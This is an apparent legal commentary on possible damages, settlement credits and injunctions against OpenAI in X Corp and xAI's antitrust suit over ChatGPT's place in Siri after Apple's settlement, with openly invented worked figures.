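If the jury finds that the ChatGPT deal was an unlawful agreement, OpenAI would owe the full amount even if jurors think Apple was mostly to blame. Antitrust law applies joint and several liability, which means each defendant can be responsible for the entire award, as Chambers explains. The rule matters for Count 1 and the conspiracy count, which accuse Apple and OpenAI of acting together.

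OpenAI could not recover part of any damages from Apple. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981). A buyer of ready-mix concrete had accused Texas Industries of fixing prices with other, unnamed firms. Texas Industries learned who they were during discovery and asked the court to make them contribute to any damages it owed. The Supreme Court found no right to contribution in federal statutes or judge-made law. It left the matter to Congress, which has not created such a right.

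Defendants can agree to split a judgment. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2022), a group of defendants conceded that they wanted their agreement to eliminate or soften joint and several liability. The court noted that few judges had found such agreements unlawful or even criticized them. The law firm Orrick (2024) reports that the Supreme Court later declined to review a decision upholding such an agreement.

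Nobody has reported an agreement of this kind between Apple and OpenAI. Some such agreements require a company that settles to have the plaintiffs drop its share of their claim against the other defendants. Judge Pittman called Apple's settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, which he could hardly have done if it contained such a term, so OpenAI probably doesn't have that protection.

### Credit for Apple's payment

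OpenAI gets credit for what Apple paid, because plaintiffs may not collect twice for the same loss. In *Sciambra v. Graham News Co.* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that the judge must triple the damages before deducting the settlement.

Joseph Sciambra, a magazine distributor in New Orleans, lost his supply when his wholesaler, ARA, sold its local business to a competitor, Graham, and both stopped selling to him. Graham settled and ARA did not. The trial judge put the loss at $255,632, subtracted Graham's $165,000 settlement and tripled the remaining $90,632 to get $271,896. Tripling before subtracting would have given $601,896. The Fifth Circuit ordered a new calculation of the loss itself, but Pittman must follow its rule on the order of these steps for the federal claims.

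Texas courts would probably also triple the damages before deducting a settlement. The state's antitrust statute has no rule on how to credit a settlement, but the Texas Supreme Court addressed the question in an insurance case, *Stewart Title Guaranty Co. v. Sterling* (1992). A jury had found that a land buyer lost $200,000, and two other defendants had already paid him $400,000 in settlement. Deducting that amount first would have left the title insurer owing nothing, which Justice Gonzalez wrote would give a windfall to a defendant who refused to settle. The court tripled the damages first, so the insurer owed $200,000 plus interest and fees. The same reasoning fits a willful antitrust violation. Without a finding of willfulness, Texas law would not triple the damages, so it would not matter which step came first.

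### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Nobody has proved a loss, and Apple's payment, if it made one, is secret. If L is the loss for which OpenAI is liable and S is the credit for Apple's settlement, then before fees and interest OpenAI owes:

3L − S

| Invented facts | Calculation, in billions of dollars | OpenAI owes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss of $1 billion; Apple paid $200 million | 3 × 1 − 0.2 | $2.8 billion |
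| The same, but with the deduction before trebling | 3 × (1 − 0.2) | $2.4 billion |
| $300 million of the $1 billion came from Apple's separate acts; full credit for Apple's payment | 3 × 0.7 − 0.2 | $1.9 billion |
| The same, but with credit for only half of Apple's payment | 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 | $2.0 billion |
| Joint loss of $50 million; Apple paid $200 million | 3 × 0.05 − 0.2 (below zero) | Nothing |
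| Joint loss of $1 billion under Texas law only, with no finding of willfulness; Apple paid $200 million | 1 − 0.2 | $0.8 billion |

Reducing the joint loss would save OpenAI three times as much as an equal increase in Apple's payment. OpenAI would save $900 million by showing that $300 million of the loss came from Apple's own decisions, such as how it ran the App Store, but only $300 million if Apple paid an extra $300 million.

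Even if the jury finds against OpenAI, the company could owe no damages if X Corp and xAI's loss was small. Best Buy won a trebled award of $22.4 million in its suit over LCD screen prices, but $229 million in settlements more than offset it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2013). A similar result is possible in Fort Worth because Grok would probably have won few Siri requests.

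X Corp and xAI can try to reduce the credit by arguing that part of Apple's payment was for the two counts that OpenAI did not face, which Apple's settlement presumably also covered. *Effect of Judgment Sharing/Indemnification Agreements on Advisability of Settlement*, a section of a legal practice guide, warns of "complex allocation problems" in this situation. In *Gulfstream III Associates, Inc. v. Gulfstream Aerospace Corp.*, for example, Mitsubishi paid an aircraft buyer $1.8 million to give up both its antitrust claims and any claims about an earlier settlement between them. There is no obvious way to divide a single payment like that between the two sets of claims.

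### A settlement without cash

Apple may have settled with something other than money, such as a place for Grok in Siri or lower App Store fees on X subscriptions, but OpenAI could still seek a settlement credit. In *Bay, Ltd. v. Mulvey* (2024), Justice Huddle quoted an earlier Texas definition of a settlement that included "money or anything of value".

In that case, a construction company's manager had used the company's workers and materials to improve a ranch he leased from the Bishop of Corpus Christi. The manager settled by agreeing to a $1.9 million judgment against himself, payable at $750 a month. The bishop went to trial, and the jury awarded the company $458,426. The company argued that the manager would never pay the full $1.9 million, but the Texas Supreme Court credited all of it against the jury's award, except $175,000 that related to the manager's home. The credit reduced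 the award to zero.

Under the decision, the defendant must first show the court the settlement agreement or other evidence of the amount. The defendant then gets credit for the full amount unless the plaintiff proves that some of it was for a different injury. Stroh notes in *Settlement Credits* that the rule against double recovery can apply even where the Texas statute on shared liability does not. Pittman doesn't have to use the Texas burden of proof for the federal claims, but it would be a sensible starting point. To meet that burden, OpenAI would need to see the settlement.

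A place in Siri has no list price, but experts could estimate its value from the profit it would bring xAI or from what other companies have paid for similar placement. Apple's own cost would be a poor measure, because the credit exists to stop the plaintiffs from collecting twice. In another hypothetical example, if Siri brought 5 million new users to Grok and 2% of them paid $300 a year, xAI would receive $30 million a year, or $90 million over three years, before costs. That is small compared with $1 billion in damages trebled to $3 billion.

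Both sides would have to make arguments that seem inconsistent. X Corp and xAI say that exclusion from Siri did them enormous harm, but they would want the judge to put a low value on access to it. OpenAI would tell the jury that Siri brought it little business, then tell the judge that a place there was very valuable. X Corp and xAI have the better explanation, since a place beside several other chatbots in 2026 is worth less than being one of the first in 2024.

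### Why Apple's exit can cost OpenAI more

Apple's exit ended two counts, but OpenAI was not a defendant on either, so it could not have owed anything on them. On the joint counts, the most OpenAI could owe has fallen by the amount of Apple's payment, from $3 billion to $2.8 billion in the example. But OpenAI would probably pay more after a loss than it would have with Apple still in the case, because X Corp and xAI could have collected from either company, and Apple has far more cash. If the two had each paid half, OpenAI would have paid $1.5 billion.

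Like OpenAI, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which writes engineering standards, remained a defendant in an antitrust case after others had left it. The jury found a loss of $3.3 million, and the other defendants had settled for $800,000. The trial judge deducted the settlements before trebling the loss and ordered the society to pay $7.5 million. *Sciambra* requires trebling first, which would have produced $9.1 million. In *Hydrolevel v. ASME* (1980), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the society's liability but sent the damages back for recalculation.

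OpenAI has a reason to settle even if it expects to win. A 10% chance of owing $2.8 billion has an expected cost of $280 million, and settling would also save OpenAI the expense of a trial.

### What a court could order OpenAI to do

In their complaint, X Corp and xAI ask for an injunction to stop the conduct they challenge. The judge, not the jury, would decide whether to grant it. Because past losses alone are not enough, the companies would have to show a significant threat of future harm from a violation that is about to happen or is likely to continue or recur, as the Supreme Court explained in *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* (1969).

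Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so Pittman could not simply tell OpenAI to stop harming competition. He could order OpenAI:

- not to enforce any term that limits Apple's freedom to add other chatbots;
- not to ask Apple for such a term in future contracts;
- not to retaliate if Apple adds a competitor, for example by withdrawing ChatGPT from Siri.

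*Epic Games v. Google* (2025) shows that a private plaintiff can win an order like this. A jury found that Google unlawfully protected its Android app store, and the judge barred Google for three years from paying phone makers, which were not defendants, to keep competing stores off their devices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order, though Epic and Google later settled and asked the judge to change it.

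OpenAI might argue that any order should protect only Grok. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court said injunctions should give the plaintiffs complete relief but generally go no further. X Corp and xAI could answer that a ban on excluding one chatbot would do little for competition if OpenAI could still exclude the rest.

Stronger orders are less likely. Pittman could in theory make OpenAI share the prompts it received through Siri, much as Judge Mehta ordered Google to share search data. But OpenAI's privacy commitments to iPhone users should have left it with little to share, and many of the remaining prompts would contain personal information that users never agreed to give xAI. An order to remove ChatGPT from Siri would take a useful feature away from iPhone owners and interfere with Apple's contract rights, and it would not add Grok to Siri.

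### What a court can no longer order Apple to do

Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone who knows about the order and helps them break it. Apple is no longer a party, but it could still be in contempt if it worked with OpenAI to keep an exclusivity promise that the injunction prohibited. It would not violate the injunction by leaving Grok out for its own reasons.

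The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Zenith*. The trial judge had issued an injunction against Hazeltine Research and its parent company, although the parent had not taken part in the trial. The Court threw out the order against the parent because no judge had decided, in a proceeding where the parent could defend itself, that it was helping its subsidiary.

Pittman therefore can't order Apple to let Grok into Siri, change how the App Store ranks it, review its updates faster or feature it on the "Must-Have Apps" list. X Corp and xAI would have struggled to win some of these orders even with Apple in the case. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court was wary of remedies that force companies to deal with rivals and require judges to supervise the details. Ranking millions of apps is the sort of daily business decision a judge would not want to oversee.

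*Sciambra* shows how much the choice of defendant matters. Early in that case, the trial court ordered Graham to supply magazines to Sciambra, who was back in business within days. It did not order ARA to supply him because ARA had left the New Orleans magazine business. In the Fort Worth case, Apple can give Grok access to Siri, as Graham could supply magazines to Sciambra, but OpenAI cannot.

An order from Pittman against OpenAI would help xAI get Grok into Siri only if OpenAI's contract is keeping it out and Apple would add it once free to choose. Apple may have promised in the settlement to add Grok. If so, xAI could rely on that promise and would only need OpenAI not to interfere.

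### Whether the request could become moot

A request for an injunction becomes moot, meaning the court can no longer decide it, when an order would change nothing. Apple could make X Corp and xAI's request moot before the trial by letting iPhone owners choose Grok in Siri. Adding only Claude would weaken the request but not make it moot.

Courts are usually suspicious of a defendant who stops the disputed conduct and then says the case is over. *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) requires such a defendant to make it absolutely clear that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to happen again. That suspicion makes less sense if the change comes from Apple, which is not a defendant and which OpenAI does not control. OpenAI would still need to show that nothing in its contract could shut Grok out later.

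OpenAI could also, on its own, make a permanent written promise never to enforce exclusivity against Apple. It says the contract is not exclusive, so it should lose nothing by doing this. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike promised never to sue a smaller shoe company over its existing designs or close copies of them. The Supreme Court held that the promise ended the dispute because it was broad and Nike could not take it back. A similar promise from OpenAI might persuade Pittman that an injunction was unnecessary, even if he did not consider the request for one moot.

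The claim for damages would survive any of these changes, but opening Siri to Grok would give the experts an end date for calculating losses. Each month excluded from the calculation would reduce the damages OpenAI would owe by three times that month's loss.
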